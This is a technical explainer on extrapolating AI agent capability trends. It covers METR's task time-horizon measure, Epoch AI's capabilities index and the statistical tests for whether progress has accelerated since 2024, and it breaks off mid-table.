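# Extrapolating AI capability trends: telling acceleration from noise in forecasts of agent autonomy

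## What a doubling forecast is and the ways it can fail

A doubling forecast predicts that some quantity will keep doubling at a fixed interval because it has done so in the past. The best-known example is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who saw the density of components on a microchip double roughly every year and predicted that the doubling would continue. A 2026 New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express, compared Moore's law to a newer chart that tracks the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, and software that lets it take many steps in a row toward a goal. Forecasters extend the line on that chart to estimate when agents will be able to do work that takes a skilled person a week or a month.

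Most of the measurements in this debate come from three organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that has tested AI models since 2023. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects benchmark results and studies trends in them. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, including skill at cyberattacks.

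### The time horizon and its doubling time

METR's measure starts from the time a skilled human needs for a task. One task is to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. This takes a human 56 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure. The shortest of the paper's five sample tasks, picking out the right kind of file from four file names, takes three seconds, and the longest takes eight hours.

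An agent attempts all the tasks and tends to fail more often on longer ones. Its time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. A model with a horizon of 56 minutes has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes as long as the conversion program. Some researchers also report the horizon at 80% success, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter. "Time horizon" without a percentage means the 50% version.

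METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task repeated, not as a thousand-hour task. An agent with an even chance of success overall may not have an even chance on each task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times come from contractors who were new to the project, so someone who knows the code may finish a two-hour task much faster.

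If the horizon's doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year. METR's March 2025 figure of seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times a year. Four months, which is closer to some later estimates, gives 2^3, or 8 times a year. Kwa and colleagues count a month of full-time work as 167 hours, so a one-hour horizon has to double about 7.4 times to reach one month. That takes a little over four years if each doubling takes seven months, and about two and a half years if each takes four.

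### What "nonlinear" means here

On an ordinary chart, growth of this kind is a curve that stays near the bottom and then rises steeply. Charts of time horizons often have a logarithmic vertical axis instead, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 minutes is as tall as the step from 1 to 2 hours. If the horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). Its logarithm is log *h*₀ + (*t*/*d*) log 2, which is a straight line in *t*. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

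So a straight line on such a chart is already exponential growth. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told The New York Times that her team had not expected "such a straight line". When people in this debate ask whether progress has become nonlinear, they mean whether the measurements have departed from the straight line, which can happen in at least five ways. The table gives an invented series for each, in minutes, with a measurement of the best available model every six months. The undisturbed trend doubles every six months.

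| | Month 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Outlier | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Level shift | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
| Slope change | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 2,560 | 10,240 |
| Superexponential growth | 10 | 20 | 50 | 150 | 525 | 2,100 | 9,450 |
| Levelling off | 10 | 19 | 37 | 66 | 109 | 163 | 216 |

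An outlier is a single measurement that departs from the trend, and later measurements return to it. A level shift is a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher starting point. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, called an acceleration when the rate rises. In the table, the doubling time falls from six months to three, so the horizon quadruples at every step instead of doubling.

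In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking rather than changing once. The growth factor in the table therefore climbs from 2 to 2.5 to 3 and so on, and the series curves upward even on a logarithmic chart. This can be hard to tell apart from a slope change. In the table's last column, the superexponential series reaches 9,450 and the slope-change series reaches 10,240. Epoch AI has noted that its own test for accelerations looks for one breakpoint, whereas real accelerations might be more continuous.

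Levelling off means following an S-curve, which begins like an exponential and then flattens. Its row in the table follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 320 minutes, yet the first three readings are within three minutes of the straight line. One reason METR gives for not fitting such curves to its data is that, without any sign of slowing, tiny differences in the early points produce very different ceilings. That is a fair reason to leave the ceiling out of the fit, but because early points look so similar with or without a ceiling, a good exponential fit so far is weak evidence against one later.

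### One surprise, three explanations

At month 18, the outlier, the level shift and the slope change have all produced the same four numbers (10, 20, 40, 160), so no statistical method can tell them apart using those numbers alone. Evidence from outside the series might help, such as a switch to a new training method or a test that happened to contain many tasks suited to the model.

Six months later, the next reading is 160 if the jump was an outlier, 320 if it was a level shift, and 640 if it was a slope change. Perfect measurements would distinguish the three, but if each reading can be off by a factor of two in either direction, a reading of 320 fits all of them. Waiting longer makes the slope change easier to identify, since by month 36 it is eight times as high as the level shift. But the level shift stays twice as high as the outlier's series, so only more precise or more numerous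 measurements can distinguish those two.

An outlier leaves the old forecast unchanged. This level shift brings every milestone forward by six months, while this slope change halves the remaining wait for each future milestone. Someone who mistook the level shift for a slope change would predict a horizon of about 171 hours at month 36, more than a month of full-time work, when the true figure would be 21 hours.

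### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon depends on one collection of tasks. Epoch AI's alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. It uses many because individual benchmarks become saturated, which means the best models score near 100% and too few hard tasks remain to tell them apart.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which is high when the benchmark's tasks are all of similar difficulty. The expected score is

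score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A fitting program then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores together, which in the paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that link their tests.

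The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the public scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between models and changes in the trend's slope are informative.

The calculation doesn't use task lengths. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that their capability values rose nearly linearly with the *logarithm* of METR's time horizons (R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). The same models can therefore show linear progress on the index and exponential growth in horizons over the same period. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. It also reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that conversion rate, 14 points equal 2.8 doublings, so horizons grow about sevenfold a year, doubling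 every four months or slightly longer.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, calls the two charts essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, and doubts that either axis measures capability. The spacing of index points assumes that every benchmark follows the same logistic shape. Horizons use real minutes, but Lewis suggests that the time people need grows very quickly as tasks get harder for them, in which case the exponential may reflect how humans work on hard problems as much as how AI improves. He also finds it awkward that, if horizons are amounts of capability, each doubling adds as much as all earlier progress combined, so one version update could add more than the field's entire previous history.

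This is a serious objection to statements about how much better one model is than another. It is a weaker objection to a forecast in the measure's own units, such as the date at which some model will reach a 167-hour horizon on tasks like METR's. It applies more strongly to a claim that AI in general has accelerated, because that claim requires a scale whose units stay the same size throughout.

### Jumps that come from the scale

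Under the logistic formula, equal gains in capability can produce unequal gains in benchmark score. If α is 1 and a model improves two units at a time, from 4 units below a benchmark's difficulty to 4 units above it, its scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Progress is steady, but the scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A further two units would add less than two percentage points, so a real jump in capability at that stage could go almost unnoticed.

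Joining tests together can also make steady progress look like acceleration. If a unit of capability adds 5 points on the easy half of the combined test and 10 on the hard half, scores will rise twice as fast once models reach the hard half. Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024 on both METR's and Epoch's measures, though he concedes that his case is far from conclusive.

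Pass/fail scoring produces the most dramatic effect. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. As a model's success rate on each step rises smoothly from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and finally 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11%, 35% and 90%. On a chart of whole-task results, the ability would seem to be missing for a long time and then appear suddenly.

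Machine-learning researchers have argued about such charts since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", skills that are absent in smaller language models and appear abruptly in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness came largely from the scoring. The model's chance of getting each token (a word or piece of a word) right improved smoothly, and many of the jumps disappeared when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones.

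Later work has narrowed that conclusion. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the model's pre-training loss, its average error at predicting text, had fallen below a threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that continuous measures smooth some jumps but not others. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in small models using internal diagnostics rather than pass/fail scores, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some genuine ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the dispute as open.

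That argument concerned growth with model size and training, so it doesn't establish whether progress has accelerated over time. But it is a reason to replot a surprising result on a continuous measure before calling it a jump. METR's horizon is partly protected against false jumps, even though each attempt counts only as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks that take humans from one second to 30 hours, and no single task can move the estimate far when many others are near the model's limit. This protection is weaker at the top of the range, where there are few tasks. METR now warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

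## METR's seven-month line of March 2025: how the trend was fitted

The seven-month doubling time comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025). Kwa and colleagues timed people on a set of tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and worked out a horizon for each model. They then fitted a line showing how horizons grew with release date, using frontier models released since 2019, meaning those that were the best measured at their release. They later revised the paper, added "Software" to its title and presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

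### Timing people and testing models

The 170 tasks come from three collections. HCAST supplied 97, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps of software work that take people between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these short tasks, called software atomic actions (SWAA), to measure models from before 2023, because OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything longer than a minute. The writers finished the tasks before seeing any AI attempts, to avoid favouring particular models.

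METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the HCAST tasks, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Its own staff timed the SWAA tasks with a web app, because the usual set-up added several seconds of overhead. In total, people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two successful attempts took one hour and four hours, the length would be two hours, compared with an ordinary mean of two and a half. METR had no usable successful attempt for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

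Each model attempted each task about eight times, usually with the same simple software for running Python and command-line commands. On tasks with a graded score, such as the speed of an optimised program, an attempt succeeded if it reached a human-level score.

### Finding the 50% point

Kwa and colleagues assumed that a model's chance of success falls along a logistic curve as the logarithm of task length rises:

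*p*(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the model's horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped function that appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index. A higher β means that success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. The fitting program takes *t* and the outcome of every attempt as input and finds the *h* and β that best match the outcomes. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

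On this suite, β averages roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed in 65% of attempts at 30-minute tasks, 35% at two-hour tasks and 23% at four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

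Some tasks belong to families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one member of a family can often do the others. The fit therefore weights each task in a family of *n* by 1/√*n*, so a family of four crosswords counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

### Drawing the line

The last step is an ordinary least-squares regression of log horizon on release date, which finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. If the line rises by *b* doublings a day, the doubling time is 1/*b* days. The paper's March 2025 version reported a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) of 171 to 249 days. In the revised version, Kwa and colleagues used 12 frontier models and got 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of models released since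 2023 on a revised task suite, kept the old values for earlier models, and got 196 days.

To calculate the interval, Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time drawing a random sample of task families, tasks and attempts. A sample with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon, which moves the line up without tilting it much. They are therefore more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon.

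The line has an R² of at least 0.96, but individual models can still fall well above or below it. The horizons cover about 11 doublings, from a couple of seconds for GPT-2 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the models were evenly spaced over that range, an R² of 0.96 would mean a typical miss of 0.6 doublings, which is a factor of about 1.5, or more than four months of progress. A new model could therefore land that far above the line without any change in the trend.

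In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues explain why they didn't try more flexible curves. A straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, both fitted poorly. A double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows, would fit at least as well as a plain exponential because it includes the plain exponential as a special case. But the plain exponential already fitted closely with two parameters, and with so few models, they thought extra parameters would mostly fit noise. They also decided against random-growth models like those economists have fitted to world output, because such models often give very uncertain forecasts.

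This is good reasoning for describing the past. For forecasting, it means the published interval accounts for uncertainty about the slope of a straight line but not for the possibility that the trend will bend.

### How well the slope held up

Kwa and colleagues first fitted the trend to models from 2023 and 2024 only, without the SWAA tasks. The horizon doubled about every six months, but the error bars were very wide, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. They then wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the series back to 2019. The line through the recent models, now including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a doubling time of 191 days. When they extended this line backwards, it roughly predicted the older models' horizons. This is their most convincing check, because the older measurements were not used to fit the line.

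Success rates change abruptly at one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins, which could have distorted a line fitted across both. But the line fitted without SWAA has nearly the same slope, so the distortion can't be large.

The trend at 80% success adds limited information to the trend at 50%, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Its doubling time was 213 days in the March 2025 version, almost the same as at 50%. If the slope β is similar for all models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and must grow at the same rate. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors at METR warns that the two are not fully independent. Better results on the hardest tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because they flatten the fitted curve.

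The team also varied the weighting of task families, added random noise to the human times, dropped the RE-Bench tasks, and replaced release dates with estimated training dates. None of this changed the result much.

METR also checked the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, with human estimates of how long an engineer who knows the code would need. Models' time horizons doubled faster on this benchmark, about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The table shows the horizons in minutes.

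| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the time horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and almost six times on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues suspected that SWE-bench Verified's time estimates caused the difference. They had contractors attempt four problems that were supposed to take under 15 minutes, and the contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy problems take much longer than their labels, the weaker models' horizons are underestimated and the SWE-bench Verified trend is too steep. Four problems are a small sample, but the explanation fits the table, where the gap between the two horizons is widest for the weakest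 models and has disappeared by o1.

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks in other fields. For science questions, competition mathematics and programming, horizons were between 50 and just over 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For computer use, such as clicking through websites, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, take people a median of about 112 seconds, and *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that the best systems of the time scored a little over 40% on it. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. On video questions, the length of the video had so little effect on difficulty that METR didn't think a horizon was meaningful.

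None of these fields showed growth slower than exponential. METR calls each result noisy, since many of the human times are estimates and some benchmarks publish only overall scores. It also suspects that researchers build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would bias the comparison towards fast-moving fields. The study supports exponential growth as a common pattern, but doubling times ranged from two to 20 months, so it gives no reason to expect a seven-month rate elsewhere.

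### From one hour to one month

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. The horizon would reach a working month after 7.4 more doublings, which would be in June 2029 if it doubles every seven months and in August 2027 if it doubles every four.

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate is late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The revised paper starts the range in mid-2028. Their central date is probably later than June 2029 because they extended the fitted line, which was below Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fitting only the six models from 2024 and 2025 makes the date about two and a half years earlier, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a web summary of the paper.

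An error in the slope changes the forecast much more than an error in the starting point. OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, was eight doublings short of a one-month horizon, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would make it 4.8 years later.

The 80% interval doesn't account for whether the results carry over to real work or whether the growth rate will change, which Kwa and colleagues considered the main sources of uncertainty. They expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat and automated AI research to speed it up. They were less sure about the new practice of training models to take many actions in a row. They thought it more likely to speed up progress for years, but the fast growth of 2024 might instead be a one-time boost from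 it.

### Self-contained tasks

The longest task in METR's suite takes about 30 hours, so a forecast of a one-month horizon extends two and a half doublings beyond any task METR had. It isn't obvious what tasks of that length should look like. METR's are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. The January 2026 note considers whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. The note concludes that this question has no right answer, because METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction.

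Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks for 16 features that make a task "messy", such as limited resources, a changing environment or unclear scoring. Each additional feature lowered success rates by about eight percentage points. But performance improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. The tasks were only moderately messy, with an average of 3.2 features and a maximum of eight. The team estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

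METR also gave three models some real problems from its own code. Contractors took five to 18 times as long to solve these as the code's maintainers, and the models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. The models failed it in all 30 attempts. METR therefore compares the horizon to the work of a new hire or an outside contractor.

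If useful work in a company required a horizon ten times as long as METR's scale suggests, reaching it would take another 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the seven-month rate. That is a long delay, but the trend would still be exponential.

METR's use of tasks that a program can grade could affect the slope itself, because developers can train models on any such task. The January 2026 note says that a gradable test would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to not overstate real-world ability at all, which is hard to achieve.

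### Does the logistic curve produce the straight line?

Some critics suspect that the method itself produces the trend. Someone can reproduce nearly the same line from each model's overall success rate and the task lengths, without knowing which tasks each model solved. In METR's July 2025 study, horizons estimated from overall scores were usually within 25% of the originals.

This happens because the task lengths range from one second to 30 hours, a span of almost 17 doublings. If the tasks were evenly spaced over that range on a logarithmic scale, solving another 6% of them would roughly double the horizon, almost regardless of the curve fitted. Models whose overall score rose by six percentage points every seven months would then reproduce METR's trend.

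The critics are right that a horizon contains little information beyond the overall score and the list of task lengths. But the method doesn't make scores rise steadily from year to year, and if they had stalled for two years, the horizons would have stalled too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the model for estimating horizons doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth is "entirely empirical".

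The trend does not need a logistic curve either. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considers a curve based on an agent being equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, measured in human time. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by its 50% horizon. Under this curve, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon, not far from the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

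METR's formula has a problem because it treats each doubling of the time a task takes a human as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve instead, using 228 tasks and 26 models from METR's later data. Difficulty for AI barely rose between two and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

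In Kwa and colleagues' data, the frontier time horizon rose during 2024 from about six minutes with Claude 3 Opus to 39 minutes with o1. Almost all of that rise falls inside the flat stretch, so part of the year's apparent speed-up may come from the tasks.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Only 14 tasks in the original suite take between one and four hours, the range the best models passed through during 2025. The January 2026 note largely accepts this as a fair criticism. Error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and they have grown as models approach the top of the suite's range. The note's author sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

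An error of this size hardly affects a trend fitted over six years and 11 doublings. It matters more when comparing two models released six months apart, because the seven-month trend predicts that their time horizons will differ by a factor of only 1.8, which is smaller than the error on either estimate. Such comparisons are somewhat more precise than the individual errors suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

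The slope depends slightly more on GPT-2's horizon than the note suggests. According to the note, it is much the same whether that horizon was half a second or three seconds. A line through only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six years apart, would give a doubling time of 5.6 months with the half-second value and 7.1 months with the three-second value. Including the models in between reduces the difference, but GPT-2 still has a large influence because it is so much older than most of them.

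The human times have a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of those on METR's revised suite are expert estimates rather than averages of timed attempts. Counting only successful attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where people often fail more than half the time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to the people they had hired, it gave a horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They attribute much of this shortfall to the payment scheme, which rewarded people for giving up early and moving on.

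A bias that changes all the estimated task lengths by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Even a bias that grows with task length has little effect on the long-run trend. If the longest tasks take twice as long as METR's figures, correcting them would add at most one doubling to the 11 since 2019 and shorten the doubling time by about half a month. But a seven-month trend gives only 1.7 doublings a year, so the same correction could raise the number of doublings in one year by more than half. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so errors in their estimated lengths could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

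## The faster trend since 2024: testing for a change of slope

When Kwa and colleagues revised their paper in 2025, they added OpenAI's o3 model, released that April. Its horizon of 110 minutes was above the long-run line, and they reported a p-value of 0.006. If the old trend still held, a model would fall at least that far from the line about six times in a thousand. They cautiously suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024.

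One high reading is weak support for a faster trend. If o3 attracted attention only because it was high, the relevant figure is the probability that at least one of the 12 models would stray that far by chance, which is about 7%. The doubling time for the 2024 models alone changed from 104 days in the first version of the paper to 143 days in the revised one, so a handful of models doesn't determine a slope precisely. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and they said they had low confidence in a separate trend for those years.

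### Time Horizon 1.1

METR had more data in January 2026, when it published Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its task suite and testing software. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or estimated human time of 53 others, for a total of 228. The tasks it removed or changed mostly had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also switched from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, but it attributes only a small part of the changes in the results to the switch.

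METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and fitted lines to the frontier models among them. The table shows the doubling times, with confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

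The doubling time for the whole series barely changed, partly because the oldest models kept their old values, but the more recent trends became steeper. The estimated time horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. A line through only those two models would have a doubling time of 159 days on the old suite and 109 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

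The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. However, METR's interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so we would expect their estimates to be closer than the interval allows. The choice of tasks can therefore change a measured growth rate by a quarter, which is a large fraction of the acceleration being tested.

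### Choosing a start date

The three doubling times in the new suite correspond to annual growth by factors of about 3.6, 6.9 and 17. Each correctly describes some part of the same series, so the forecast depends largely on which start date the forecaster chooses.

A trend line that starts later will be steeper if progress really sped up, but it will also be steeper if it starts at the end of a lull, and 2023 was a lull. On the new suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. A line that begins in 2024 leaves out those eight months without progress and includes all the growth that followed.

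Chance also affects short periods more than long ones. If *n* models are spread evenly over *T* years and typically miss the true line by *s* doublings, the standard error of the slope is roughly

*s*√12 / (*T*√*n*).

Models in METR's original data typically fell about 0.6 doublings from the trend line. With that much scatter, the slope of a line fitted to eight models over two years has a standard error of 0.37 doublings a year. If horizons were still doubling every 196 days, the fitted doubling time would usually be between about 140 and 320 days. METR's 89 days is well outside that range, so ordinary scatter among models is unlikely to explain it. The lull and the choice of tasks could still account for part of the difference.

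The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes may also have exaggerated growth in 2024. But it can't explain the fast growth that followed, because that growth was above 30 minutes. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a doubling time of 113 days.

### One line against two

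Instead of choosing a start date, an analyst can estimate the date of the change together with the slopes. The usual model is a line with one bend:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* · max(0, *t* − τ)

Here *y* is the index score or the logarithm of the horizon, *t* is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is *b* before the breakpoint and *b* + *c* after it, so the slope ratio is (*b* + *c*)/*b*. A straight line is the special case in which *c* is zero. The bent line therefore always fits at least as well, but it is justified only if it improves the fit by enough to warrant its two additional parameters, *c* and τ.

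The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common way to decide. It adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly the line fits:

BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line, *n* is the number of points and *k* is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. The gap between two models' BICs also gives an approximate Bayes factor, exp(gap/2), which multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred model.

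Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports this test on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. It tried 5,000 breakpoints, and the best was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85, although the headline figure is a 90% acceleration.

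The BIC was 50.4 for the single line and 47.0 for the bent one. With 17 points, the bent line's two additional parameters add 2 ln 17, or 5.7, to its BIC, so the bend has to reduce the squared error by 28% to offset this. It reduced the error by about 40%. The Bayes factor in favor of the bend is 5.7. Someone who thought beforehand that an acceleration was as likely as not should now put it at 85%, while someone who began with odds of four to one against should put it at 59%. That is moderate evidence, and Epoch AI's resampling is consistent with it: the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 random resamples of the frontier models.

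The size and date of the change are much less certain than the headline suggests. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ratio of the new slope to the old one runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and its interval for the breakpoint from March 2023 to August 2024.

Epoch AI found a similar change in METR's time horizons, a 40% acceleration, but dated it to October 2024. An independent analyst who ran a piecewise test on METR's frontier models also found that a bent line had a lower BIC than a straight one, this time with the break in the first half of 2024. The analyst then refitted the line thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. Half of the resulting breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, although one in 20 fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. The tests are therefore better evidence that the slope changed than of when it changed.

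### The bias from searching for a breakpoint

An analyst who tries thousands of breakpoint dates and keeps the best one will usually find some improvement in fit even in a series without a real break, because noise makes some dates look better than others. The BIC counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, which can be too small a penalty for such a search. Dropping models at random can show whether the result depends on one or two models, but it doesn't solve this problem because every sample still contains mostly the same models with the same errors.

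Ho and colleagues measured this problem by simulating models whose capability rose at the historical rate and then faster from a known date. They added noise and gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks. They estimated capabilities from the scores in the usual way, fitted a line with one bend to the best models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

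With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the test detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise mattered more than any other factor, and an eightfold increase made detection take about four times as long. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the test falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that one had occurred by at most 1/0.38, or 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further study.

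On the real scores since 2023, they found a breakpoint in April 2024 and a slope ratio of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2. Adding the sparser data from earlier years lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. The narrow miss means little because an estimate this uncertain could easily have landed on either side of the threshold. Epoch AI's later figure of 1.85 is similar but isn't independent confirmation, because both analyses use largely the same benchmark scores.

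A line with one bend also cannot represent a sudden jump, because its two parts must meet at the breakpoint. If a new training method lifted all models by several points and progress then continued at the old rate, the best-fitting bent line could still have a steeper second part. To tell a jump from a change of slope, an analyst has to allow the line to jump at the breakpoint as well as change slope.

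### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a comparison that allows for this. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of progress:

| Curve | Form | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | A constant rate |
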